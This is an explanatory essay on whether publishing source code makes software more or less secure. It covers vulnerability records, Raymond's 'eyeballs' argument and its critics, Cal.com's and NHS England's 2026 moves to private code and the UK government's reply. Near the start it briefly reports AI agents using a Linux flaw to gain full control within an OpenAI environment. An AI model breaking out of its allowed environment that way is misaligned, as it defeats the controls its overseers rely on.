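# Open-source versus closed-source software security: the evidence, and what it implies for publishing AI lab security designs

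## Open source, closed source and how security is measured

An organisation that builds software can publish how the software works or keep that private. It has the same choice about its defences, such as which checks guard its network, who may enter which system and where it stores its keys. Programmers, companies and governments have argued for more than twenty-five years over which choice leaves an organisation harder to attack. Some agree with the programmer Eric Raymond that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Others answer that attackers can also read what is published, and some think that openness by itself makes little difference.

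AI laboratories now have to decide whether to publish their security designs, the plans of their own defences. They hold models that others would like to steal, and they ask the public to trust protections that outsiders cannot inspect. The attacker may also be inside already. SC Media's *CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* (2026) says that AI agents reportedly used a flaw in Linux, an open-source operating system, to gain full control within an OpenAI environment.

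Source code is the text that programmers write. A compiler translates it into a compiled program, or binary, which is the form that a computer runs. A skilled person can slowly reconstruct a rough version of the source code from a binary, but without the programmers' comments or most of the names they chose. Open-source software has source code that anyone may read and reuse, while the owner of closed-source software keeps the source code private. Customers of closed-source software get only the binary, or no copy at all if the program runs only on the owner's servers.

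Permission to read code is separate from permission to change it, though people who argue about openness often confuse the two. The database engine SQLite shows the difference. Its code is in the public domain, so anyone may copy, modify or sell it. But SQLite describes itself as "Open-Source, not Open-Contribution", and takes patches only from people who have signed an affidavit giving up their copyright. Willison (2025), in *Copyright Release for Contributions To SQLite*, retracted his claim that the project refuses outside contributions, after its creator, D. Richard Hipp, told him that it is merely "very selective". Willison then searched the project's history and found 38 account names that had recorded a change, two of which probably belong to one person. Anyone can therefore look for flaws in SQLite, but very few people can fix or plant one in the official copy. Some owners of closed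 code, meanwhile, show it to governments or hired experts under contract.

### The life of one vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to gain access or do harm. A hypothetical example is a flaw in a document server that offices install on their own machines.

A vulnerability can begin when a programmer adds a feature for fetching older versions of a document but forgets to check the user's permission, as the server does before it opens the current version. Anyone with an account can then read the old versions of every document on the server. If the server is open source, the programmer may be a stranger whose change was accepted by a maintainer, the person who decides which changes enter the project, and any outsider who follows the project can see the new code the same day. If the server is closed source, only staff and contractors could have made the mistake,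 and only they can catch it before release. This vulnerability is accidental, whereas a backdoor is a way in that somebody puts into a program on purpose.

Months or years may pass before anyone finds the flaw. With open code, the finder could be a customer, a student, a criminal or someone running an AI system over the files. They can read the function, see that the check is missing and test the flaw on their own copy. With closed code, only staff can normally read the source. Outsiders can take the binary apart, ask a running server for old documents and see what it returns, or use fuzzing, which means automatically feeding a program malformed input until something goes wrong. Testing the server would work rather well for this flaw, since an attacker needs only an account. Source code helps much more with flaws that depend on conditions hardly anyone would hit by guessing. The makers of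 either kind of program can also commission an audit, a time-limited expert search that usually ends in a report.

The finder now has to decide whom to tell. A criminal tells nobody and writes an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that uses the flaw. A vulnerability is called a zero-day if attackers use it or it becomes public before a fix exists. An honest finder writes to the maintainers or the company, normally in private, because attackers would also see a public message. The finder can point to the faulty line in the open server and attach a corrected one, but for the closed server the finder can describe how to reproduce the problem and then wait for the company to fix it.

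Attackers sometimes find flaws before defenders do. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) describes such a case in Connect Secure, Ivanti's remote-access appliance. Intruders combined three flaws in the appliance to gain a foothold in customers' networks. The security firm Volexity discovered the attack and reported it to Ivanti, which has since fixed all three flaws.

Software makers usually publish a notice about a flaw when they release the fix or soon after, and the flaw gets an entry in a public catalogue. If a closed-source company's own staff find a flaw, the company can also fix it in the next release without telling anyone, and few outsiders will ever learn that it existed. An open-source project can avoid saying what a change is for, but the change is in a public history where anyone may recognise it as a security fix.

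In this example, the patch, the change that repairs the flaw, is one line long. Anyone can write it for the open server, and an office can add it to its own copy the same afternoon, though only a maintainer can put it into the official release. Only the company can write the patch for the closed server, but customers can switch off the old-versions feature in the meantime. Attackers study patches because they show where the flaw was. They can read an open patch directly, sometimes before the release that contains it, but for a closed one they have to compare the old binary with the new. Because a patch is new code, it can also introduce a new flaw.

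A patch protects an organization only once it is installed. Fixes to open-source code can involve an extra step, because other products reuse the code and each of their makers has to pass the fix on. When Google fixed a zero-day in its Chrome browser in November 2026, the same flaw needed patching in Microsoft's Edge and other browsers that share Chrome's open-source base (Krebs on Security, 2026). Delay is dangerous with either kind of code. Attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, but according to figures issued with *BOD 22-01*, a since-replaced order from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), they were using 42% of those flaws on the day of disclosure, 50% within two days and 75% within 28 days. An organization that patches late may therefore do so after attackers have already got in. In the Ivanti case, the company's own integrity checker missed the intruders'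 activity, so customers who had patched and got a clean result still could not rule out a break-in.

### The public records

Most studies of open and closed software count CVEs. A CVE is an identifier in the catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. According to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the catalogue dates from 1999, and the non-profit MITRE maintains it with US government sponsorship. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* explains that software vendors, open-source projects, bug-bounty services and research groups can also assign CVEs, by becoming numbering authorities for an agreed range of products. The authority reserves a number, then publishes a record with a description and at least one public reference. A record that should no longer stand remains on the list with the status "rejected". Many software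 makers therefore help determine their own CVE counts. In IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026), the co-founder of one numbering authority says that some flaws get a CVE almost at once and others only after weeks or months.

NIST copies every record into its National Vulnerability Database, and for years, until April 2026, it aimed to add a severity score and a list of affected products to each. Submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and although its analysts completed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, they could not clear a backlog that began in early 2024. NIST now adds details only to the records it ranks as most important, and it no longer routinely gives its own score where the submitter has supplied one (NIST, 2026). This makes it harder to compare the severity of flaws in open and closed products, because more of the scores now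 come from the submitter, which may be the vendor.

The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its base score runs from 0 to 10 and reflects the flaw's own properties, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network. Two further groups of metrics can adjust the score for changes over time and for the place where the software runs. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* cautions that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". For example, the missing permission check has the same base score in a law firm as in an office that stores nothing sensitive.

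CISA keeps a much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. It adds a flaw if the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it in the wild, and there is a clear remedy, such as an update. CISA counts attempts as well as successes, so the list may include flaws that attackers have tried to use but never used to break in. An attack on a honeypot, a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract intruders, is enough, but scanning or a researcher's demonstration is not.

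US federal agencies have to act on it. In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a directive, partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on unpatched systems. Agencies now weigh whether the system faces the internet, whether the flaw is on the KEV list, whether an attacker could automate the exploit, and how much control the exploit would give the attacker. For the worst combination, agencies must fix the flaw within three days and check for intruders, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (2026). They no longer have to rank their repairs by CVSS, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*.

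### Flaws present and flaws published

All these records contain only flaws that somebody found and published, so their counts rise when people search more as well as when the code is worse.

Suppose that the document server has 200 vulnerabilities and a rival product has 50. Few people have looked at the first, and the catalogue lists 20 of its flaws. The rival has attracted a crowd of searchers, and the catalogue lists 40. Going by the records, the rival is twice as bad, when in fact it has a quarter of the flaws. In symbols, the published count is

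C = N × f × p

where N is the number of flaws present, f the share of them that someone has found, and p the share of those found that end up in a published record. For the document server that might be 200 × 0.2 × 0.5, and for its rival 50 × 0.8 × 1. Researchers want N and can see only C. Opening the code may well raise f, since more people can read it, and p, since quiet repairs are harder to hide, even if N stays exactly where it was. A high count for an open program can mean careless programming, or busy readers, or honest record-keeping, and the number alone will not tell them apart.

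Microsoft, whose Windows is closed source, was fixing around 100 vulnerabilities a month in late 2025. It shipped more than 1,400 fixes in October 2026 and 1,093 in November, for a total of over 5,100 in the year, according to Krebs on Security. Microsoft credits advances in AI with helping it find so many, so the increase does not mean that Windows became ten times less secure in a year. Open-source software has had large batches of fixes too. A single Firefox release in November fixed almost 100 CVEs.

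The CVE catalogue as a whole has grown in the same way. Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) reports that FIRST, an association of security response teams, counted 49,972 CVEs in 2025. FIRST's middle forecast for 2026 was about 59,000. By 18 September the 2026 total had passed 67,000, and SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) cited a projection of 96,000 by the end of December. Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026) reported that the total passed 100,000 in mid-November. The increase may not all be real discoveries, because AI tools also produce credible-looking reports that someone then has to check.

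Known exploitation grew more slowly in 2026 than the number of published flaws, which more than doubled. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), a technology firm's own count, has 324 additions to the KEV list by 27 November, 45% more than the 224 in the same part of 2025. Most of the growth came from August onwards, when there were 152 additions, about twice the 72 in the same period of 2025. It would therefore be rash to conclude from the slower overall growth that attackers are ignoring the newly published flaws.

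The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit is just as hard to interpret. An Ivanti executive told Krebs on Security that about 95,000 vulnerabilities had received CVEs in 2026 and that 217, or about 0.2%, had reached the KEV list. He seems to have counted only flaws with 2026 numbers, since KBY Technologies found 231 of those a little later, plus 93 older flaws that were added to the list during the year. CISA used to say that attackers had exploited just under 4% of known vulnerabilities. The drop to 0.2% doesn't show that software became safer, because attackers have had only months to exploit the flaws in the newer figure, and AI has helped to inflate the total.

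Research on open and closed code measures four quantities, and a result about one does not settle the others. The first is the number of flaws present, meaning all the vulnerabilities in a program on a given day, including those nobody knows about. Researchers can only estimate this number, for instance from how quickly a fresh search turns up new flaws. The second is the number of flaws found, which CVE counts approximate, though they omit flaws that the finders kept to themselves. The third is time to repair, which should run from the day the maker learns of a flaw to the day a patch is ready. Outsiders often know only the publication date, and users stay exposed until they install the patch. The fourth is the number of successful attacks, which matters most to an organisation choosing between open and closed software. It is also the most poorly recorded, because victims often keep quiet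 and the KEV list has a single entry for a flaw whether attackers used it once or on ten thousand networks. Publishing source code could increase the flaws found, reduce the flaws present and leave the number of successful attacks unchanged in the same year.

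## The case that open code becomes safer

The best-known argument for open code began as an explanation of how Linux got debugged. Its creator, Linus Torvalds, released new versions early and often, at first sometimes more than once a day, and Eric Raymond wanted to know why the result worked so well. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* he contrasts a small group that polishes a program for months between releases with a crowd that gets each new version almost immediately. He is comparing ways of developing software, not closed code with open code, and one of his examples of the small group's work is the core of Emacs, a text editor whose source anyone could read.

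In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond claims that if a project has enough beta-testers and co-developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone". His line about eyeballs is an informal version of this claim. Each tester uses the program differently and brings different tools, so a bug that baffles one person may be plain to another. Testers have to report to a coordinating developer but hardly need to talk to each other, so adding more of them creates little extra coordination work. Raymond accepted Torvalds's correction that the person who finds a problem is usually not the one who understands it, and that finding it is harder.

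The crowd in this argument runs and changes the program, which is more than having permission to read it. The chapter is about bugs in general and does not discuss security. Raymond tests his law by arguing that Linux should have collapsed under undiscovered bugs if the law were false, but a system can run for years without crashing and still have many security vulnerabilities.

Raymond soon applied the idea to security himself. In an interview with Nadeau, *Eric Raymond* (1999), he said that with closed code "only the bad guys ever get to see bugs", and noted that cryptographers do not trust a cipher until their peers have reviewed it. A year later newspapers reported that Microsoft programmers had hidden a backdoor in the FrontPage web server software, where it had apparently been for four years. In *Microsoft -- Designed for Insecurity* (2000) Raymond replied that a backdoor in Apache,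 the open-source web server, would be unlikely to last four days. He argued that many people who ran Apache compared each new version with the last, and that attackers knew this and would not bother to try. Two days later, in *Designed for Insecurity* (2000), he conceded that one of the people who had found the backdoor had retracted the report, and that a badly configured server might have been the cause. He still held that nobody can trust code they cannot see.

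In *If you can't stand the heat* (2001), he also predicted that security holes in open programs would be infrequent, the break-ins relatively minor and the fixes fast. The record was mixed. Laurie, who worked on the Apache and OpenSSL repairs, describes in *Open Source and Security* a summer when Apache, OpenSSH, BIND and OpenSSL all turned out to have serious holes within weeks of each other. Much of the internet ran on these open programs. The patches did come out quickly.

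### Exposure over time

Hoepman and Jacobs (2008), in *Increased security through open source*, make the argument more carefully by separating three things that people tend to call security. They define a system's security as the number and severity of its vulnerabilities. Its exposure is the likelihood of a successful attack, which also depends on whether attackers know about the flaws, how hard the flaws are to exploit and how attractive the target is. Risk combines exposure with the damage an attack would do.

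Publishing the source code of an existing program adds no flaws, so the program's security doesn't immediately change. Its exposure probably goes up, because attackers can see the flaws more easily. Hoepman and Jacobs accept this, but argue that exposure comes down again as readers find flaws and somebody fixes them.

Over the years, a closed program's exposure climbs towards the level it would have had if the owner had published the code at the start. Attackers can take the binaries apart, and some keep the flaws they find secret so that they stay useful. Customers still believe the exposure is as low as it first seemed, because they cannot examine the code themselves. Independent evaluations are expensive and therefore rare, and each covers only one version. When a flaw becomes public, only the owner can patch it, which may take months, or may never happen if the owner has dropped the product,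 as Microsoft had with Windows NT Server 4.0.

The argument depends on how long the early period of high exposure lasts. Hoepman and Jacobs call it short, citing evidence that patches for open software come out almost twice as fast, but that covers only the time after somebody has found the flaw. If readers take ten years to find it, attackers can study the published code for all that time. The argument also assumes that users can readily update the software, so Hoepman and Jacobs exclude devices with built-in software.

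### Four mechanisms and what each predicts

Hoepman and Jacobs give several reasons why openness should make software more secure in the long run. Each could be right even if the others are wrong, so it is best to test them separately.

More people can look for flaws in open code, and different people will find different ones. If this makes open code safer in practice, flaws should survive for less time in a popular open program than in a comparable closed one. New searches of old open code should find fewer and fewer flaws, and honest readers should report most flaws before attackers use them. A program that hardly anyone reads should gain almost no security from being open.

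Openness also lets customers check the code themselves, or choose a firm to check it, instead of taking the maker's word. Hoepman and Jacobs say that this tells users how exposed they are but does not by itself reduce their exposure. Laurie doubts that customers who look through the code will find many bugs, but thinks they can learn how careful the author was. If independent checking works, people should find problems that the owner kept quiet about, especially backdoors, once the code is public.

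David Wheeler's survey of the debate, *Open Source Security*, describes one such case. Between 1992 and 1994, the software company Borland put a backdoor into its database server InterBase, where it stayed for at least six years. Borland published the source code in July 2000, and outside developers found the backdoor that December. This was a success for openness, though finding the backdoor took about five months in a program that far fewer people watched than Apache. Attackers could also have found it earlier without the source, because a simple dump of the readable text in the binary revealed it.

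Anyone can repair open code, even when its maker will not. Laurie compares users of open software to drivers, who can choose who mends their car even though most of them are not mechanics. Users can also remove parts of the program they do not need. If this is right, open programs should be patched sooner after a flaw is disclosed, and repairs should continue after the original makers have given up. But users still have to install the patches. So many people ignored the OpenSSL fixes Laurie had worked on that a worm was soon spreading through unpatched machines.

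Programmers may also work more carefully when they know that others will read their code. Hoepman and Jacobs expect developers of open code to write more cleanly and use better testing tools, because sloppy work would hurt their reputations. The cryptographer Vincent Rijmen, whom Wheeler quotes, thought this more important than the number of readers. The expectation of being read could improve the code even if nobody ever read it. If programmers do respond this way, open code should have fewer flaws on the day of release, and programs that were open from the start should have cleaner code than those opened later. Leaked closed code should also look worse than open code of the same kind. Hoepman and Jacobs mention the "horrible programming errors" that researchers found in leaked code from Diebold's voting machines, but one bad closed program is weak evidence without a comparable open one.

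### Pooling the cost of AI review

In 2026 the argument from many finders was extended to AI systems, which someone has to pay to run. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a company network. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text by which AI companies bill), costing about $12,500. The model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, and the institute saw no sign that increasing the budget had stopped helping. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) concludes that if this holds, defenders have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers do, and Linus's law "expands to include tokens". Companies that depend on the same open library can all pay to search it, and together they can probably afford more than any one of them could.

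Willison (2026) takes this to mean that open libraries become more valuable relative to the private replacements that companies can now have an AI write, since all of an open library's users share the benefit of the tokens spent on securing it. Perkins, the founder of the software company Unkey, applies the same reasoning to closed vendors. He argues that they have to fund every scan themselves, while open ones get a "shared defense budget".

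The argument works better for Willison's comparison than for Perkins's. Suppose that 1,000 companies use a library and each spends $200 a year on searching it for flaws. The library gets $200,000 worth of review a year, which a company with its own private replacement would have to pay for alone. But a vendor that sells a closed product to the same 1,000 companies can add $200 a year to each bill and buy the same amount of review. Microsoft can evidently afford it, given its AI-assisted surge of fixes in 2026. Open code has an advantage only if outsiders do searches that no customer would have funded, or search in different ways. Raymond's testers were useful because they differed from one another, but a thousand companies running the same model over the same files may mostly find the same flaws. Breunig himself adds that attackers will spend more on searching a widely used package, because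 a flaw in it is worth more to them.

In *Cal.com is going closed source*, Pumfleet cited AI-driven attacks as the reason the scheduling company closed its code. Discourse (2026), a company that makes open-source forum software, replied that attackers can already study the parts of a web application that run in the browser and probe the rest from outside, so closing the repository mainly stops outside defenders from seeing the whole codebase. Discourse calls this a "reduction in defensive capacity". It reported fixing 50 security issues in a single monthly release after AI scans that ran for days.

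But Discourse's own staff ran those scans, and a closed vendor could have done the same. The 50 fixes are better evidence that expecting strangers to examine its code pushes a company to look for flaws first, which Discourse calls a "useful urgency". Discourse also says that a full scan costs about $2,000 at retail prices, or around $50 on a subsidised subscription, whereas a year earlier it was spending tens of thousands of dollars on scans by outside firms. A closed vendor can easily afford the new prices alone. Pooling the cost matters much more if Breunig is right that defenders must keep buying tokens for as long as attackers do.

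### Whether anyone reads for security

Elias Levy, who moderated the vulnerability mailing list Bugtraq, answered Raymond in April 2000 in his article *Wide Open Source*. He pointed out that attackers had been the first to find many holes in open programs, and that defenders sometimes learned of a hole only when they found an attacker's tools on a compromised machine. He also described how Trusted Information Systems gave customers the source code of its Gauntlet firewall and expected them to check it. Very few ever sent in a bug report, and Levy wrote that "nobody, it seems, is reading the source."

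Wheeler notes that Gauntlet was a poor counterexample to Raymond's law because it was not open source. Customers could read the code, but the company kept extensive exclusive rights to it, so anyone who improved it was working unpaid for somebody else. This defence also limits where the law applies. If people read code mainly to use and change it, an organisation that publishes something only for inspection should expect few readers.

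A better example is Mailman, an open-source program for running mailing lists that John Viega helped write before he knew much about security. In *The Myth of Open Source Security*, published in Datamation, he admits that his code had glaring holes for three years, through which an attacker could get into the operating system. Anyone with a basic search command and a little knowledge of security could have found them in seconds. Thousands of people installed Mailman, but nobody reported the holes, apparently because they all assumed that someone else had checked. Viega eventually noticed them himself. The case also counts against the argument that writing code in public disciplines programmers, since they can't avoid security mistakes they don't know how to recognize.

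Viega explains that most people open a source file to change something, and they read only the part they want to change. Experts can miss flaws too. The file-transfer server wu-ftpd had fewer than 8,000 lines of code, and both hackers and auditors had examined it many times, yet several flaws survived for years. An automated tool flagged one of them as possibly exploitable. Researchers studied it for a couple of days and decided it was harmless, but an expert audit more than a year later showed that they were wrong. In 2000, Viega still thought the advantages of public code far outweighed what attackers gained from it. By 2004, according to Slashdot's *Open Source Security*, he was arguing that open software might be less secure than commercial software because its readers did not look for security problems in a structured way.

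Laurie explains why Raymond's law applies poorly to security. Software is reliable if it does what people expect when they use it as intended, and secure if it does so under all circumstances. Ordinary users run into ordinary bugs and complain, but they almost never run into a vulnerability, because the program behaves normally until somebody deliberately does something unusual. The missing permission check in the document server would not have bothered any honest user. Laurie thinks the law does hold for repair, since many people can help fix a flaw once somebody has found it. But Torvalds had called finding bugs the harder part, and having many users does little to help find security flaws.

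Openness therefore needs people who deliberately search for flaws. In *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* (2014), written in the month when the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL became public, Steven Bellovin argued that what matters is that "people really look", using automated analysis tools as well as their eyes. Such people used to be scarce, partly because the work is so tedious that even many experts dislike it, according to Viega. AI systems have made it much less tedious. In April 2026 Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the open-source download tool curl, described a "security report tsunami" (quoted in Willison 2026). He said that many of the reports were really good and that he was spending hours a day on them. For curl, at least, the old objection that nobody reads for security no longer holds, and the scarce resource is now the maintainers' time.

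## The case that open code helps attackers

People who think open code is less secure accept that honest outsiders find flaws in it, but argue that attackers gain more from reading it than defenders do. A criminal can run the same AI systems that produced the many good reports of flaws in curl, and keep the results secret.

One reason is that an attacker needs a single flaw, while a defender has to fix them all. Suppose that a program has 20 vulnerabilities and its defenders fix 18 of them, which would be very good work. An attacker who has a 10% chance of finding each of the other two has a 19% chance of finding at least one. If reading the source code doubles the chance for each flaw, the total rises to 36%. Outside readers would then have to remove one of the two remaining flaws just to bring it back down to 20%. When the chances are small, the attacker's overall chance of success is roughly

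S ≈ r × a

where r is the number of flaws that remain and a is the attacker's chance of finding each one. Opening the code makes a program safer only if it reduces r by a larger factor than it increases a.

Reading code also usually takes less effort than probing a running service. An attacker who probes has to guess what the program does with each input, and the owner may notice the attempts and block them. With the source code, the attacker can trace any input through the program on their own computer, where the owner can't see them.

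A commenter on Hacker News argued that attackers also have more to gain from running AI agents over open code than "good samaritan defenders" do. This is reasoning rather than evidence, and some outside defenders do look for flaws. GitHub's security team says in *How to scan for vulnerabilities* that it has used AI to report more than 80 flaws, including one that let anyone sign in to a chat application with any password, although the team is paid to do this work.

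### How much the source code helps

Few figures exist for how much an attacker gains from the source code. In *AI Is Finding Critical Vulnerabilities Faster Than Teams Can Fix Them*, Ahmad gives one from Hex Security, the AI testing company he founded. Access to the source code increased the number of vulnerabilities that AI systems detected on XBow, a public benchmark, by about 20%. By the formula above, outside readers would need to remove about a sixth of the remaining flaws to offset that gain.

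The benchmark result is weak evidence. Ahmad does not give the detection rates with and without the source, and if probing alone found most of the flaws, the source could not have added much. He also does not report how long each search took, although the argument is largely about how much effort it takes to find flaws. And his company sells the kind of testing he recommends.

*Open source is collapsing under AI-powered threats* (2026), a Cal.com press release, gives a much larger number. It cites Ahmad as saying that open-source applications are five to ten times easier to exploit than closed ones. To offset that, readers of the code would have to remove 80% to 90% of the remaining flaws. The release gives no data for this claim or for the Cal.com chief executive's statement that "100× more hackers" are now studying open code.

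### Hiding code to buy time

Hardly anyone defends relying on secrecy alone, because it leaves the owner unprotected once somebody steals the code or finds a flaw without it. Ahmad, writing on Cal.com's own site, says that being closed source "doesn't make you safe by default".

It is more reasonable to hide code while repairing it. Suppose that an AI scan turns up 100 flaws and the programmers can fix ten a week. If closing the code delays attackers by three months, the programmers can finish in time. The same three months are worth very little if nobody is fixing anything, or if attackers already have a copy. So an organisation that closes its code to buy time should be able to say what it will repair and when it expects to finish. (Leaks of closed code, which come later, show what happens when the secrecy fails.)

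### Cal.com

On 14 April 2026, after five years as an open-source company, the scheduling company Cal.com announced that it had moved the production code for its service to a private repository. Its chief executive, Pumfleet, argued that finding a way into an application used to take a skilled person a lot of time, but that anyone can now have an AI search public code systematically. He compared open code to "the blueprints to the vault". He also complained that each AI security product finds different vulnerabilities, so a company can't tell when its code is secure. If he is right, a defender has to run all of them, because an attacker could use any one the defender skipped to find a vulnerability the others missed.

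The company still publishes Cal.diy, a version for people who want to run the software themselves. According to Williams, in *Moving to closed-source*, it includes the scheduling engine, the booking system and the app store. Cal.com removed automated workflows, single sign-on, analytics, the features for teams and organisations, and several others. It also replaced the AGPL licence with the much more permissive MIT licence. The AGPL requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to share the source. Former Cal.com interns maintain Cal.diy.

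It is hard to tell how much closing the code hides. Pumfleet says the production code has diverged a long way from the public version, with major rewrites of the parts that handle logins and data, so old copies may be a poor guide to it. But Williams describes programmers copying security fixes between the two codebases while they maintained both, which means the two had some flaws in common. Where they still share code, a public fix to Cal.diy could show attackers where to look in the closed product. The French site Developpez reports, in *Cal.com ferme son code source à cause des IA comme Claude Mythos*, that business and paying users will be invited to the private repository, so an attacker might need only a paid account to read the code.

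Williams also says that Cal.com's separation of public and closed code "comes down to commercial and enterprise features". The basic booking code, which any attacker would want to study, is still public. The security argument may still be sincere, but closing the rest protects the company's paid features as well as its customers' data.

Critics answered that AI makes secrecy pointless. FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree* cites a test in which an AI model worked out what a 1986 Apple IIe program did from its raw machine code and found a bug. This is a good reply to a company that ships binaries to its customers, but a weaker one to Cal.com, which runs most of its software on its own servers, where outsiders can't get the binaries. Secrecy probably delays attackers longer for a hosted service than for a program that people install.

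Pumfleet hopes Cal.com can return to open source one day, but he gave no date and no test for when it would be safe. The company does not appear to have reopened the code since.

### NHS England

NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, followed two weeks later. Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at the health service's digital unit, NHSX, reported on his blog, shkspr.mobi, that a guidance note called SDLC-8 went out to staff on 29 April. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* quotes the main rule, that all source code repositories "must be private by default" from 11 May. Teams that wanted an exemption had to declare it by 6 May, and a public repository now needed an exceptional reason and the Engineering Board's approval.

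The note warns that public repositories can reveal more than flaws in the code, including architectural decisions, configuration details and other context. It adds that AI models such as Mythos can take in large amounts of code and draw inferences from it. An attacker could use this material to work out how systems fit together across an organisation, which makes it more like a security design than a single faulty line of code.

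A spokesperson said that NHS England was "temporarily restricting access" to some code while it assessed the impact of AI, and would still publish code where there was a clear need. Saif Abed, a cybersecurity consultant, told Digital Health News that this was a sensible temporary step. He also expected NHS England to publish a threat assessment and a funded response plan. *Open by Default After AI* (2026), a guest article by Sal Kimmich and Simon John for the Open Source Security Foundation, reports that NHS England had published no threat model by September. NHS England also did not say publicly when the restriction would end, as Root.cz's *Britové se bojí Mythosu a mění pravidla pro veřejné repozitáře* points out.

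Nobody outside NHS England seems to know exactly what prompted the order. Kimmich and John state that it followed reports of vulnerabilities from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos for defensive work. Eden offers the same explanation as a guess. There were signs of a change before Mythos was public. NHS England removed its open-source policy pages in December 2025 and called this a routine clean-up. Root.cz reports that a source working with NHS England gave two other reasons, security concerns and doubts that the organisation could maintain open software.

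Eden objected that most of the repositories hold data sets, internal tools, guidance and page designs, which could not realistically lead to a security incident. He pointed out that NHSX had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app, which millions of people installed, and that this caused no incidents. But one well-staffed national project is weak evidence about hundreds of less prominent ones, and Eden helped to write the policies that NHS England was abandoning. He also claimed, without giving data, that AI tools are "just as effective against closed-source", but Ahmad's benchmark is some evidence against this.

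The closures were partial, and counts in mid-May ranged from nearly 200 repositories to more than 850. Näder (2026), in *Public code does not stay public by itself*, writes that at least 152 more repositories across four NHS-related organisations have disappeared from their public addresses since the start of September. About a third of these organisations' repositories have gone since May, including code for vaccinations, screening and health statistics. Näder works for the Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns against the closures, and a repository can disappear from its address for other reasons, such as a move. But in late November, more than six months after the temporary policy began, he found no sign that NHS England had reversed it.

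### The UK government's reply

On 14 May, three days after the NHS deadline, the Government Digital Service (GDS) told the public sector to keep publishing its code, as The Stack's *UK gov tells public sector to keep publishing code* reported. Its guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, does not name NHS England. In shkspr.mobi's *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source* (2026), Eden nevertheless called the guidance "brutal" and read it as a complete rejection of the closures.

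GDS agrees that published source code can "modestly reduce attacker uncertainty" and speed up an attacker's analysis, and that AI may increase this advantage. But it argues that the main causes of risk are weaknesses in the running system and slow repairs, and that publication creates neither. Like Discourse, it also argues that attackers can probe a service without its source code, and it adds that defenders can use the same AI tools.

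GDS gives no figures to support these claims. It attributes its ranking of the causes to "user research" that it does not describe, and it cites AI Security Institute evaluations as evidence that AI models are getting better at attacks. As models improve, source code could become more or less useful to attackers, depending on how well the models can attack without it. Both GDS's "modestly" and NHS England's opposite view are therefore informed judgements.

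Firmer evidence supports the warning that closing published code may not remove the exposure, because other people may already have copied it. Eden arranged for a backup of every NHS repository. Hackaday's *The Code The British Government Doesn’t Want You To See (Any More)* (2026) describes a wider archive of code that UK government bodies have withdrawn, most of it mundane web and data-analysis work. Such copies go out of date. Closure can keep attackers from reading newer code, so it becomes more useful as programmers replace the old code, but it does little about old flaws that nobody has fixed.

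GDS would keep openness as the default and allow narrow exceptions. A team that wants to close its code has to write a short threat model stating who the attacker is, what they would gain from publication, and how that could realistically lead to harm. The exception should have a time limit, and somebody should periodically decide whether to renew it. GDS fears that closure otherwise becomes "a one-way door" because private code gradually becomes harder to publish safely, and NHS England's experience so far fits that prediction.

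Teams must also meet a minimum standard, with a named owner, a contact for reporting vulnerabilities, agreed deadlines for patches and no passwords or keys in the code. GDS lets a team use the exception only once its system meets this standard. If the team can't repair its system quickly, GDS wants the organisation to provide the staff or retire the system, not rely on secrecy. The teams that most need more time for repairs therefore can't close their code to get it. GDS has a point that secrecy can make repairs seem less urgent, but a hospital service can't always hire programmers or shut down within a week, and GDS doesn't say what it should do in the months before it can.

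The standard also depends on more care than many public bodies have taken. Chris Nesbitt-Smith, a researcher at the security firm ControlPlane, used two of Anthropic's Claude models to examine 349 public codebases from 33 UK public-sector organisations. He found problems such as vulnerabilities and leaked credentials in two-thirds of them, according to ITPro's *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases*. The Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals, had left a working credential in its code for 18 months. Anyone who found it could read and change files across the organisation's entire Microsoft 365 system.

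In this case publication did create the danger, because it let everybody see a credential that had been visible only to staff. The Inspectorate says that its monitoring caught Nesbitt-Smith's activity immediately, that it fixed the problem within 20 minutes of his report and that no data breach occurred. The monitoring could detect someone using the credential but not just reading it. Making the repository private would have hidden the credential from new readers, but the Inspectorate still had to revoke it in case somebody had copied it during those 18 months.

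## The case that openness alone changes little

Access to the source code helps both attackers and honest testers find flaws faster. Opening the code may therefore leave fewer flaws in a program, but it makes each remaining flaw easier to find. Anderson (2002), in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, argues that in a large program under ideal conditions these two effects cancel out, so in the long run it makes no difference whether the code is open or closed. He did not think real conditions were ideal, and he wanted people to stop arguing about openness in general and look for what favours attackers or testers in a particular case.

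### Why testing pays off slowly

The argument starts from a result about ordinary bugs. If a bug shows up in a share q of random tests, its chance of surviving t tests is e^(−qt). A bug that shows up once in 100 tests therefore has a 37% chance of surviving the first 100 and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. A program with only one bug would therefore become reliable rather suddenly.

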